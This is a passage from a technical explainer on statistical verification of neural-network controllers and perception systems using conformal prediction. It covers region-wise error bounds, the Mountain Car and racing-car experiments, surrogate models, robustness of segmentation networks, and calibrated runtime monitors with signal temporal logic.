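In this formula, ηᵢ is the error bound in the state's region, wᵢ is the number of recorded states in that region, and t is the time step. The formula gives more weight to frequently visited regions. It also gives more weight to early steps, because an early error widens every later reachable set. With γ = 0.9, a state at step 20 has about an eighth of the weight of one at the start.

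Some boxes contain no recorded states, but a reachable set may enter them. Geng and colleagues merge each empty box with the neighbour that has the lowest bound. The guarantee still holds if they merge the boxes before calibration, because the calibration runs then test the merged region as a whole.

### Keeping the number of cases under control

When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the verifier has to propagate it separately with each region's bound. These branches can split again at later steps, so their number can grow exponentially.

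Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches. When a step exceeds the limit, their algorithm groups sets whose centres are close together and replaces each group with one set that contains them all. Merging [0.35, 0.50] and [0.45, 0.65] gives [0.35, 0.65], which adds no unreachable states, but merging [0.1, 0.2] and [0.6, 0.7] gives [0.1, 0.7], most of which the system can't reach. The proof remains sound in both cases because the merged set contains both original sets, but poor merges can make the result too loose to be useful.

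### The Mountain Car experiment

Mountain Car is a standard simulated control problem. A car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the right-hand hill, so it must first reverse up the left-hand one to gain momentum. In this version, one neural network estimates the car's position from an image and another controls the engine. The controller has only 32 hidden units, so Verisig can analyse it directly. A much larger controller might have to be replaced with a simpler network.

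Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps. They used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The perception network had been trained on images with varied contrast, but the images in the recorded runs were also blurred. As a baseline, they used the time-based method of Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, setting aside different numbers of runs to choose its weights. The target was 95% for the whole run.

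| Error bound | Total width of sets over 90 steps | Widest set | Computing time | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 regions, equal shares of α | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 hours | 95.2% |
| 7 regions, optimized shares | 4.362 | 0.114 | 282.7 hours | 94.8% |
| 4 regions, optimized shares | 5.254 | 0.166 | 110.6 hours | 95.2% |
| 2 regions, optimized shares | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96.4 hours | 95.2% |
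| Time-based, 200 runs for weights | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 hours | 94.2% |
| Time-based, 100 runs for weights | 6.611 | 0.225 | 49.1 hours | 95.3% |

With seven regions, the total size of the sets was 21% smaller than with the best time-based bound, but they took more than five times as long to compute. With two or three regions, the time-based method gave smaller sets in less time. These times are probably total computing time, because the verifier worked on 200 slices of the starting range in parallel.

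The baseline's total varied between 5.508 and 6.611 depending on how many runs were used to choose the weights. That spread is about as large as the gap between the two methods, so the exact figure of 21% may not be reliable. The steady improvement from two regions to seven is better evidence that the regions help.

Optimizing the shares of α made little difference, at most about 4% of the total. Where the region borders lie matters much more. In the earlier experiments by Waite and colleagues, the widest set was 0.939 with a single bound for all positions, 0.203 with seven regions of equal width, and 0.115 with seven optimized regions. Five equal regions did worse than four (0.520 against 0.230), presumably because the borders fell in worse places.

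### The racing car

The second experiment models a tenth-scale racing car turning a corner in a hallway. A network and a statistical filter use 21 laser distance readings to estimate the car's distance from its planned path and its heading error. The controller then steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the combined error. This also creates branches, because the verifier has to follow both directions whenever the sign is uncertain. Each run lasts 50 steps, or five seconds.

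Here the gain was much smaller. With nine regions and optimized shares, the reachable sets covered 2.456 square metres, about 0.5% less than the best time-based result of 2.469. The verified distance from the wall was 20.95 centimetres, compared with at most 19.99 for the time-based method. The two time-based figures come from different versions of that method. With equal shares, the nine regions covered 2.498 square metres, slightly more than the best time-based result.

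The wall distance is the more useful result. If the assumptions hold, the modelled car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from every wall throughout a run with probability at least 95%. Every version with more than two cuts through the state space verified more than 20 centimetres, which no time-based version did, though the improvement is a modest one centimetre.

The limit on branches had a larger effect than the choice between time and regions. These are the results for the nine-region version:

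| Branches allowed per step | Area of reachable sets | Verified distance from wall | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49.3 hours |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 73.7 hours |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109.4 hours |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 hours |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 335.8 hours |

The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, a little more than halfway through the run. Using more than 100 branches only tightens the sets after that point, when the car is farther from the wall. An engineer who needs only the minimum distance to the wall could stop at 100 branches and save half the computation time.

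### Reading a measured coverage below 95%

Test coverage in these experiments is the share of the 2,000 test runs in which every error stayed within its bound. Several figures are slightly below the 95% target, and the lowest for Mountain Car is 94.2%. This doesn't contradict the theorem. If the true coverage were exactly 95%, the measured share would have a standard deviation of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 2000) ≈ 0.49 percentage points.

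The true coverage also depends on which runs are in the calibration set. With 1,800 calibration runs, as in the version that scored 94.2%, this adds a standard deviation of about 0.51 points. The two sources of variation combine to a standard deviation of about 0.71 points, so a shortfall of 0.8 points is unremarkable. Several low figures in one table are also not strong evidence of a problem, because all the versions share the same test runs.

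The racing car's coverage of 97.5% is harder to explain by chance. It probably results from the union bound over nine regions, which counts a failed run twice if it breaks the error bounds in two regions. Tighter error bounds might therefore be possible with the same 95% guarantee.

The reachable sets should contain the car at least as often as the error bounds hold, and probably more often. One large error violates a bound, but the car may stay well inside its reachable set if the other errors are small.

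### What the guarantee assumes

The law of motion must be right for the proof to hold. The racing-car model assumes that the tyres never slip, and the 5% failure allowance doesn't cover a car that slides on a dusty floor. Small inaccuracies can matter too. If the robot in the example can move 5 centimetres more or less than commanded, its reachable sets widen to [0.3, 0.7] and [0, 0.5], and the second set touches the wall. An engineer can include such a disturbance in the proof, but has to know its maximum size.

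The Mountain Car controller also receives the car's true velocity, because the network can't estimate speed from a single image. The result therefore assumes a perfect speed sensor.

The calibration runs must use the same controller as the car. A controller that brakes later brings the camera closer to the wall, which may change the errors. Changing the controller after calibration therefore invalidates the bound, even if the new one drives better. Waite and colleagues leave to future work both using data from a different controller and moving from simulation to a real system. The bounds held on blurred images because the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so this result doesn't show that the method copes with new conditions.

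The proof also covers every starting position in its initial set, but the 95% is an average over the starts in the calibration data. In Mountain Car, the calibration runs started between −0.55 and −0.45. For their table of results, Waite and colleagues computed reachable sets only for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of that range. The later experiment used 200 slices of width 0.0001, which add up to the same fifth. If all the failures came from runs that started there, they would make up 25% of those runs, so the guarantee for a run known to start in that range is only 75%. Nothing suggests that the failures are so concentrated, and calibrating with starts from the narrower range would restore the 95%.

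The regions must be chosen on separate data from the data used to calibrate their bounds, for the same reason as when choosing between two networks. Geng and colleagues use separate runs for the two steps, but a user who computes reachable sets for a dozen versions and keeps the version with the tightest set would need to recalibrate it on fresh runs.

Instead of proving safety, the engineer could use 2,000 runs of the real controller to calibrate the closest distance to the wall directly, without a model of the car. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys statistical checks of this kind. But the reachable sets from the proof can also be used to check a rule added later, such as one about a new obstacle, with no further failure probability, provided the obstacle doesn't change the sensor readings.

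### Other ways to model perception errors

The engineer can also start from the safety rule and work out how accurate perception must be for the safety proof to succeed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calls such a requirement a perception contract. For the robot's first two steps, the smallest possible distance is 0.225 − 0.75b, where b is the largest error, so the proof succeeds for any b below 0.3 metres. The engineer then only has to test how often errors reach 0.3 metres. If none do in 59 independent runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of future runs will break the contract, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049.

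Error bounds of either kind work well for estimates that are usually a little wrong, but much less well for a detector that sometimes misses an obstacle. If the detector misses the obstacle in at least one image in most runs, a 95% bound has to allow misses. A worst-case proof must then consider a detector that misses the obstacle in every image, so the car never brakes and the proof fails.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, instead model how often the detector fails. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. They split α equally among the bins, so with probability at least 1 − α, every interval contains its bin's true detection rate. The rate can also change within a bin, so they fit a smooth curve to the data and widen each interval by how much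 the curve changes across the bin. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. A model checker then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe stop that these ranges allow.

In tests with the driving simulator CARLA, the model was built from 181,000 images. A car approaching from 50 metres at 20 metres per second crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The computed safety range was consistent with this result at every bin width tested, while an earlier method without confidence intervals was wrong at every width. A worst-case proof with a 95% error bound could not have given a useful figure for a system that stops safely only a third of the time.

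Unlike the whole-run conformal bound, this approach assumes that the real detection rate varies within a bin by no more than the fitted curve indicates, and that each detection depends only on the current distance. A detector that misses half of all images misses two in a row a quarter of the time if the misses are independent, but half the time if they come from poor light that lasts for the whole run. In the second case, the model underestimates the danger. The confidence intervals also treat the images as independent, although each run supplied hundreds of similar ones. Conformal scores for whole runs allow any dependence between the steps.

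Peper and colleagues use the same kind of model and add a check for new surroundings. They guarantee, with confidence 1 − α in the recorded data, that a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. For a new environment, they collect more runs and estimate, for each small region of states, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old model's ranges. The safety result carries over if the rates lie within those ranges in every region. But the estimated probabilities are often very low in regions with little data, so Peper and colleagues recommend summarizing them by their median. The median can help detect that an environment has changed, but it doesn't support the safety guarantee, because up to half of the regions can have lower probabilities. For example, a camera that fails only near the corner could leave the median almost unchanged.

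## Proving a property of a simpler model and bounding its difference from the real one

The Mountain Car controller was small enough for the verifier to analyse directly. A network that steers straight from camera images or labels every pixel of a street scene may have millions of weights, and a verifier can run out of time or memory analysing it. The engineer can instead verify a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the real one, and use conformal prediction to bound the difference between the two.

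Suppose the car's software uses a very large network f, and the two-unit network from the first example, now called g, imitates it. The method has three steps:

1. Prove a reachable set for g. Branch and bound gave [0, 2] for every input in the unit square.
2. Draw random inputs from the square, run both networks on each, and use |f(x) − g(x)| as the nonconformity score. Suppose the conformal threshold is 0.1.
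3. Enlarge the proved set by the threshold, which gives [−0.1, 2.1].

This works because f(x) equals g(x) plus the difference f(x) − g(x). g(x) lies in [0, 2] for every input, and the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1 with probability at least 1 − α for a new input drawn in the same way as the calibration inputs. So f(x) lies in [−0.1, 2.1] with at least that probability.

The bound "at most 2.1" carries over to f, but the original specifications, "at most 2" and "at least 0", do not. A rule carries over only if g satisfies it by a margin at least as large as the error bound. The surrogate's accuracy doesn't affect coverage, but it affects how much the engineer can prove. With an error bound of 0.5, for example, the set would be [−0.5, 2.5]. A larger surrogate would probably imitate f more closely, but it would be harder to verify.

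Each calibration score compares the outputs of two networks, so calibration doesn't require measured stopping distances. The engineer draws the inputs independently, which makes them exchangeable by design. But the coverage guarantee applies to f's prediction, not to the real stopping distance.

The coverage also depends on how the engineer draws the inputs. If f and g disagree only at high speed on very wet roads, uniform draws from the square will rarely include such a case, but a car in a rainy region may encounter one every day. Readings from real driving make better calibration inputs, and they don't need labels.

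### A coverage level and the confidence in it

Since each sample costs only a run of each network, the engineer can afford to guard against an unlucky calibration set. The share of new inputs covered by the k-th smallest of n errors follows the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, as before, so

P(coverage > 1 − α) = 1 − F(1 − α),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of that Beta distribution. This guarantee has two levels. The coverage is a probability over new inputs, and the confidence, on the right, is a probability over calibration sets.

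*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* uses 8,000 samples and takes the second-largest error as the threshold. For α = 0.1%, coverage falls short only if at most one of the 8,000 samples comes from the worst 0.1% of all possible errors. The probability of that is

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.003,

so coverage exceeds 99.9% with 99.7% confidence. The usual conformal formula would pick the 7,993rd smallest error. That gives 99.9% coverage on average, but any one calibration set has only about a 55% chance of reaching it.

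Very small miss rates are also practical because each sample takes little compute. In a test on a network with 60 hidden layers and two outputs, about 8.5 million samples gave a miss rate below two in a million, with confidence above 99.9999%.

### Small controllers in place of an image-based one

A surrogate can take different inputs from the real model. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) replaced an image-based controller with small networks that use the system's true state, such as its position and speed. Training these networks requires a test facility with extra sensors that record the true state alongside each image.

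The small controller is trained to issue nearly the same commands as the image-based one and to have a low Lipschitz constant. The constant matters because reachable sets grow quickly when small changes in state cause large changes in the command. When a training step can make progress on both goals, it follows a direction between the ones that would serve each alone. When the goals conflict, the step improves the match between the controllers only in directions that leave the Lipschitz constant roughly unchanged.

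The verifier POLAR then computes reachable sets for the small controller. Geng and colleagues tried two ways of enlarging them:

- The trajectory bound compares two runs from the same start, one with each controller, and scores them by the largest distance between their states at any time. The conformal threshold enlarges every reachable set by the same amount.
- The action bound scores the two runs by the largest difference between their commands. The verifier widens the small controller's range of commands by the threshold at every step, then computes where the system could go.

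The action bound usually gives larger sets. If the commands differ by up to 5 centimetres of movement, the verifier has to allow for that difference in the worst direction at every step. In real runs some of these differences cancel out, and the trajectory bound reflects that.

One small controller may not imitate the original well everywhere. If the discrepancy is too large, the algorithm splits the region of states and trains a separate controller for each part, with a stricter accuracy target. If the discrepancy is acceptable but the proof still fails, the algorithm retrains with a smaller upper limit on the Lipschitz constant.

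The experiments used three simulated control problems: balancing a pendulum, driving the Mountain Car up its hill, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The task was to prove that the system would be in a goal set after a fixed number of steps. The researchers divided the starting states into 14,000 to 50,000 small cells and ran the verifier on each, which took about six hours per problem. They used larger regions for the discrepancy bounds, with 60 runs in each and α = 5%. The table gives the share of safe cells that each method verified.

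| Method | Pendulum | Mountain Car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction without a surrogate | 65.6% | 46.9% | 67.0% |
| Trajectory bound, one small controller | 46.6% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| Trajectory bound, several small controllers | 79.4% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Action bound, one small controller | 6.0% | 10.5% | 65.5% |
| Action bound, several small controllers | 40.5% | 26.6% | 72.4% |

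The surrogate method verified more than conformal prediction alone on all three problems when it used several controllers and the trajectory bound. On the pendulum, using a single controller did worse than using no surrogate, so the results depend heavily on the quality of the imitation.

The theorem in *Bridging Dimensions* is stronger than its conformal bound can support. It states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the enlarged sets contain every run that the image-based controller can produce from the starting region. The conformal bound covers only a run from one randomly drawn start. Suppose the image-based controller behaves badly from 1% of the starts in a region. With 60 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the third-largest error, so up to two bad runs don't affect it. The sample has about a 98% chance of containing no more than two bad runs, so the enlarged sets would usually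 leave such runs out.

Those bad starts could also fill about six whole cells of the 625 in each of the pendulum's calibration regions, so the 95% figure for a region doesn't apply to each cell the verifier approves.

The measured results were better than this worst case. For every method in the table, at least 96% of the verified cells were safe in simulation. The simulation was a limited check, because a cell counted as safe if ten runs from it all reached the goal. A cell in which 10% of starts fail would pass that test 35% of the time.

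The method also assumes that a given state always produces the same image. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Geng and colleagues added random noise to the state before generating each image. At the higher of the two noise levels they tabulated for the pendulum, the trajectory bound with several controllers verified 52.7% of safe cells instead of 79.4%, but it still verified almost no unsafe ones. The noise made the two controllers' runs differ more, which raised the calibrated bound.

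### Bounding millions of outputs together

The controllers above produce one command at a time, whereas a segmentation network labels every pixel in an image, for instance as road, building or pedestrian. For each pixel, it scores every class and chooses the one with the highest score. So BiSeNet, applied to street scenes of 720 by 960 pixels with 12 classes, has about 8.3 million outputs.

Computing a separate conformal bound for each of that many outputs is impractical, because a 99.9% guarantee for all of them together would take at least 8.3 billion samples with the union bound.

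The solution is the one used for whole runs of a car, a single score for everything that must hold together:

R = max over all outputs k of |yₖ − cₖ| / τₖ

Here yₖ is the k-th output, cₖ is its average over a separate set of training samples, and τₖ is its largest deviation from that average in the same samples. Dividing by τₖ stops the most variable outputs from setting the width for all the others. If the threshold for R is 1.2, all outputs simultaneously stay within 1.2τₖ of their averages, with the stated coverage.

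The resulting set is a box with one range per output, and it can be much too large. A sample counts as a miss if even one of the 8.3 million outputs falls outside its range, so the threshold has to allow for the most unusual output in each sample. A box also doesn't account for the tendency of neighbouring pixels' scores to rise and fall together. *Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Functional Surrogate Models* (Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem for models that imitate physical simulations by using zonotopes, shapes that can tilt to fit outputs that vary together.

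A surrogate can help because the box then only has to contain the surrogate's errors. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network or a linear model as the surrogate, computes its reachable set, and adds the box of errors. But a small model is unlikely to match millions of outputs closely, and its errors make the box larger.

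Memory is another obstacle. Verifiers such as NNV3 store a reachable set as a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear limits on the weights. Each direction contains one number per output, which takes about 33 megabytes for BiSeNet in 32-bit precision. An approximate analysis of a ReLU network adds a direction for each undecided unit, so a thousand such units need about 33 gigabytes. The box of errors adds another direction for every output.

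### Clipping the real network's output

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, by largely the same team, uses the full network followed by a clipping block as its surrogate, instead of training a small network. The clipping block moves any output outside a known set to a nearby point inside it.

Suppose f has one output and its predictions on the training samples range from 0.02 to 1.93. The surrogate leaves any prediction in that range unchanged and moves a prediction of 1.96 down to 1.93, an error of 0.03. Most errors are zero. If calibration on fresh samples gives an error bound of 0.04, the set for f extends that range by 0.04 on each side, to [−0.02, 1.97].

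When each output has many coordinates, the known set is the convex hull of the training outputs, the set of all their weighted averages. For a new output, the clipping block solves a linear program to find the weighted average that minimizes the largest error in any coordinate. The more familiar least-squares version ran out of memory on a machine with 540 gigabytes, even for the retinal scans, whose outputs have only 92,416 coordinates.

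To make the linear program manageable, the method first describes each output by a much smaller set of numbers. It finds the direction in which the training outputs vary most, removes that variation, and repeats this on what remains. The clipping block then works only with an output's coordinates along these directions. The detail this discards counts as surrogate error, so calibration accounts for it. A poor choice of directions makes the final set larger without reducing its coverage.

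This surrogate is no simpler than the network it contains, but the proof about it is almost trivial because a clipped output is in the hull by definition. No verifier analyses the network's weights, so the method works with any architecture, but nearly all the information about the network comes from samples. In *Bridging Dimensions*, by contrast, the verifier covers every starting state for the small controllers, and only the discrepancy depends on samples.

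The finished set gives each pixel a range of scores for every class. If "sky" ranges from 2.1 to 3.0 and no other class can exceed 1.8, the label is fixed as "sky". The pixel is robust if this matches the network's label for the unaltered image, and non-robust otherwise. If the highest range overlaps another, the pixel's status is unknown. The network's robustness value for an image is the percentage of the image's pixels that are robust.

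The researchers tested the method on changes to whole images and on the darkening of selected bright pixels. They used 200 test images per setting for the first three networks below. The times are averages per image.

| Images | Network parameters | Outputs | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | clipping | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | clipping | 9.8 minutes |
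| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | clipping | 18.3 minutes |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | box only | 3.5 minutes |

The first three rows have 99.9% coverage. The last has 99% coverage from only 921 samples, which partly explains its speed. Every new image needs its own samples and calibration, so analysing 200 CamVid images takes about 61 hours at the average rate. That is fast enough for testing a network before release but too slow for checking each frame as a car drives.

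To find out how loose the sets are, the researchers ran BiSeNet on a million altered versions of one street scene, with 6% of its pixels darkened. In total, the observed score ranges were 53% as wide as the computed ones. About three runs in a million fell outside the computed ranges, although the guarantee allowed a thousand, so narrower ranges could have met the same target.

The deterministic verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on the first three networks, using the same hardware. The sampling method therefore handled networks that those tools could not. The widths of the two kinds of bounds can't be compared on these networks, because the deterministic tools returned no bounds.

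### What "robust" means when the changes are random

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* defines a robust pixel as one whose label stays the same under every permitted change, but it only guarantees, with 99.7% confidence, that at least 99.9% of randomly drawn changes leave the labels of all the "robust" pixels unchanged at the same time. An attacker can search for the remaining changes, which make up as much as 0.1% of the total. VRCP's robust coverage, by contrast, holds for every change within the radius.

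The small braking network shows how this can fail. Its exact range on the unit square is [0, 2], but outputs above 1.95 come only from a corner near (1, 1) that makes up 0.094% of the square. The set [0, 1.95] therefore covers more than 99.9% of outputs for uniformly drawn inputs, but an attacker who sets both readings to 1 always gets an output of 2, which is outside the set.

The gap can be far larger with many inputs. Suppose an attacker can change each of 10,000 pixel values by up to 1 unit in either direction, and one of the network's scores depends on the sum of the changes. If the changes are drawn independently and uniformly from that range, their sum has a standard deviation of about 58 and exceeds 290 in only about three of every ten million draws. An attacker who raises every value by 1 gets a sum of 10,000. Real networks are not simple sums, but gradient attacks similarly coordinate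 many small changes in a way that random noise almost never would.

More samples don't solve this, because even with a miss rate of one in a billion, an attacker could find an input that the guarantee misses. The guarantee suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, if the engineer samples from a realistic distribution. A high robustness value is evidence that random search fails to change the labels, but a deliberate search might still succeed.

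### Probabilistic verification in NNV3

NNV3 offers this approach as a probabilistic mode alongside its deterministic analysis. The mode first searches random inputs for a counterexample, then trains a surrogate and builds an enlarged reachable set. If that set contains no unsafe output, NNV3 reports that the specification holds, just as it does after a deterministic proof. But the enlarged set may omit some real outputs, so the result holds only with the stated coverage and confidence. The same limit applies to any longer analysis that includes one such step.

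Tumlin and colleagues tested this mode on TinyYOLO, an object detector from the 2023 verification competition. They randomly chose three of the benchmark's 72 specifications, each allowing changes of one brightness level. NNV3 reported that all three held, with 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence, and took 111 to 132 seconds on each. Each run used 9,230 calibration samples, the minimum for that coverage and confidence if the threshold is the second-largest error.

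Three specifications are enough to show that the software works on a network of this kind, but not to estimate how often it would succeed. Tumlin and colleagues report no deterministic result for the same three, so it is also unclear whether a full proof was possible. An engineer could try α,β-CROWN first and use the probabilistic mode only where α,β-CROWN fails.

To check a single rule, the engineer could skip the surrogate and count how often the real model violates it on randomly drawn inputs. A reachable set is more useful when there are many rules, or when some are added later, because one calibration covers every rule about the same outputs and input distribution.

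## Checking specifications statistically when a proof is out of reach

Much of the research on "formal verification with conformal prediction" contains no proof about the system. Researchers instead check the system against a formal specification on sampled inputs or simulated runs, then use conformal prediction to extend the result to the next input or run. In their survey of this work, Lindemann and colleagues explain that the engineer aims to show that the output obeys the specification with probability at least 1 − α for an input drawn at random from a region, rather than to prove that it does so for every input in that region.

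The survey applies this idea to checking a single component, checking a whole system before deployment, and predicting a violation while the system runs. The last two tasks need rules about behaviour over time.

### Measuring how well a run obeys a rule

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for such rules. Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least 2 metres from obstacles for 10 seconds. If d is its distance to the nearest obstacle, the rule in STL is

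G[0,10] (d ≥ 2),

where G means "at every moment in the interval". Other operators mean "at some moment" and "until", and rules can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". This is enough to express, for example, that a car which drifts from the centre of its lane must return within 5 seconds and stay there for another 5.

Each run also has a robustness value ρ, the signed margin by which it satisfies the rule. The value is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. At a single moment, the robot's margin is d − 2. "At every moment" takes the smallest margin in the interval, and "at some moment" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. A run in which the robot's closest distance is 2.7 metres has ρ = 0.7, and one in which it is 1.5 metres has ρ = −0.5.

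### A calculation with 99 runs

The engineer simulates 99 independent runs and uses −ρ as the nonconformity score, so that worse runs score higher. With α = 0.05, k = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the threshold C is the 95th smallest negated margin. This is the fifth-smallest margin with its sign reversed. If the five smallest margins are −0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, then C = −0.3. The conformal guarantee is

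P(ρ of the new run ≥ −C) ≥ 0.95,

which here gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the margin, or a distance of at least 2.3 metres.

The check passes if C is below zero, which happens exactly when at most four of the 99 runs have a margin of zero or less. It is tempting to conclude that the next run will then obey the rule with probability 95%. The survey gives the exact result in a footnote, which is equivalent to

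P(C < 0 and the new run breaks the rule) ≤ 0.05.

This probability accounts for the randomness in all 100 runs, because C depends on which 99 runs the simulator produced. Once the engineer has those runs, the new run's chance of breaking the rule is fixed, and it may exceed 5%.

Suppose the robot's controller breaks the rule in 10% of runs. The engineer approves it if a sample of 99 runs contains at most four violations, which happens with probability 2.5%. After approval, the next run still has a 10% chance of breaking the rule. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the chance of approving this controller and then seeing a violation on the next run is only 0.25%.

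If the scores have no ties, the share of future runs with a margin of at least −C follows the Beta distribution described earlier, which here is Beta(95, 5). There is therefore about a 44% chance that this share is below 95%.

Lindemann and colleagues call such checks "probabilistically sound", which can be misleading. A sound verifier would never prove that a controller always obeys the rule if it breaks the rule in 1% of runs, but such a controller passes this check 99.7% of the time.

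### Components and whole systems

To check a component, the engineer samples inputs and scores the outputs. In one of the survey's examples, a small neural network predicts a robot's position ten time steps ahead. The predictions must lie inside a circle of radius 3, chosen to contain the robot's possible positions. The score is the squared distance from the centre minus 9, so it is negative inside the circle. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration samples, the threshold averaged −0.81 over 500 repetitions, which corresponds to about 2.86 from the centre.

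A network that always predicted the centre of the circle would pass the check by a wider margin, so the check doesn't establish Lindemann and colleagues' conclusion that the network reasonably captures where the robot can go. The survey also describes a version that compares predictions with true outcomes, which would detect such a network.

For a whole system, each sample is a complete run. The survey's example is a neural controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. For 228 time steps, the pole must stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 4.5 units of its starting area. The margin is the smallest amount by which the run stays inside either limit. With α = 0.05, the threshold averaged about −0.113 for calibration sets of 100, 300 and 500 runs. This means that, with probability at least 95%, the margin is at least about 0.113, so the pole stays within about 0.087 radians,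 or 5 degrees, of upright. In 500 repetitions for each size of calibration set, the bound held for between 95.0% and 95.6% of new runs.

The rule combines an angle with a distance, so the size of this margin depends on the units. Changing the units doesn't change the margin's sign, so it can't turn a violation into a success.

The survey also gives a formula for checking that a system stays inside a set throughout a run, but the formula appears to contain a mistake. It scores each run by its smallest signed distance from the set, which is negative if the system is inside the set at any point. The score should be the largest signed distance, which is negative only if the system never leaves the set.

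### Learning to imitate a model checker

A controller that passes its checks before deployment can still fail in some runs. A runtime monitor tracks the current run and predicts whether the rest of it will violate the specification, ideally early enough to switch to a safe backup controller.

Conformal monitors grew out of neural predictive monitoring, which its developers Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti review in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023). The method starts with a model checker, a program that determines whether any run from a given state could break the rule within a time limit. Model checkers are usually too slow to use during operation, so the developers run one in advance on many sampled states, train a neural network to predict its results, and calibrate the network on further states.

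For each new state, the monitor returns a conformal set that may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. A set with exactly one label gives a usable prediction, and the monitor rejects all other sets as unreliable. For a randomly drawn state, the set contains the model checker's verdict with the chosen probability. Formal verification supplies the reference labels for conformal prediction, and those labels are only as accurate as the checker's model of the system. When the checker answers "unknown", the developers label the state "unsafe".

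The guarantee requires exchangeable states, so it doesn't directly cover states recorded one after another in the same run. A new rule also requires new labels and a newly trained network.

### Two ways to calibrate a monitor

In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) predict the system's future states with a network that doesn't need retraining when the rule changes. They calibrate these predictions in two ways.

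The direct monitor calculates the robustness value, or margin, of the predicted run and calibrates it. Its score is the predicted margin minus the actual one, so a high score means the prediction was too optimistic. If the predicted margin is 0.9 metres and the score threshold is 0.4 metres, the new run's margin is at least 0.5 metres with probability 1 − α.

The indirect monitor calibrates the predicted states instead. It finds an error bound for each future time step, such that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. It then evaluates the rule for the worst states within those bounds. For the delivery robot and a fixed obstacle, the calculation at three future moments might look like this:

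| Time ahead | Predicted distance | Error bound on position | Worst-case distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.5 m | 0.3 m | 3.2 m |
| 3 seconds | 2.9 m | 0.6 m | 2.3 m |
| 6 seconds | 3.6 m | 1.4 m | 2.2 m |

If these are the most critical moments, the guaranteed margin is 0.2 metres. This is less than the direct monitor's 0.5 metres, but the engineer can see which moment determines the margin. The robot's predicted closest approach is at 3 seconds, but the smallest guaranteed distance is at 6 seconds, when the prediction is less certain. The same error bounds also work for any other rule about these states, whereas the direct monitor needs a new threshold for each rule.

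Lindemann, Qin and colleagues tested the direct monitor in the driving simulator CARLA, on a car making a long left turn. After the first 10 seconds, the car had to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane's centre. For each of two neural controllers, they used 700 runs to train the predictor, 200 to calibrate it and 100 to test it, with α = 0.05. The direct bound held in 95 of the 100 test runs for each controller. In one run with one of the controllers, the monitor predicted that the car would be safe, but it broke the rule.

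The indirect monitor was tested on a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvring to avoid the ground. The aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. The union bound was used to make all 200 error bounds hold together, which allows each step a miss rate of only 0.025% and requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with the 5,680 runs available, the formula selects the largest recorded error at every step. The aircraft obeyed the rule in every test run that the monitor predicted to be safe. But the indirect monitor's margins were visibly more conservative than those of the direct monitor, whose bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs.

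Some of this conservatism comes from the union bound, which isn't needed with a single score for the whole run. The survey repeats the comparison using such a score, with a different F-16 rule and 700 calibration runs. The direct monitor's coverage again centred on 95%, and the indirect monitor's was still much higher. The rest of the conservatism comes from the worst-case evaluation, because real prediction errors rarely all point towards a violation.

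Both monitors were calibrated for a single moment in the run. If a monitor repeats its prediction every second, the engineer can again give each run a single score, the largest error at any of the planned times.

The 95% is also not the probability that the current run is safe given what the monitor has observed. As with the permissions to brake late, violations can be more common among the runs the monitor predicts will be safe.

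The engineer also can't multiply the two failure rates. If at most 5% of runs break the rule and the monitor's bound fails in at most 5% of runs, the monitor may still miss violations in more than 0.25% of runs, because the runs that break the rule may be the ones the network predicts badly.

### Counting violations and scenario optimization

Statistical model checking, an older family of methods, usually counts how many sampled runs obey a rule. In the example with 99 runs, counting gives the same verdict as the conformal check, because C is negative exactly when at most four runs have a margin of zero or less. The conformal check also measures how narrowly the runs obeyed the rule.

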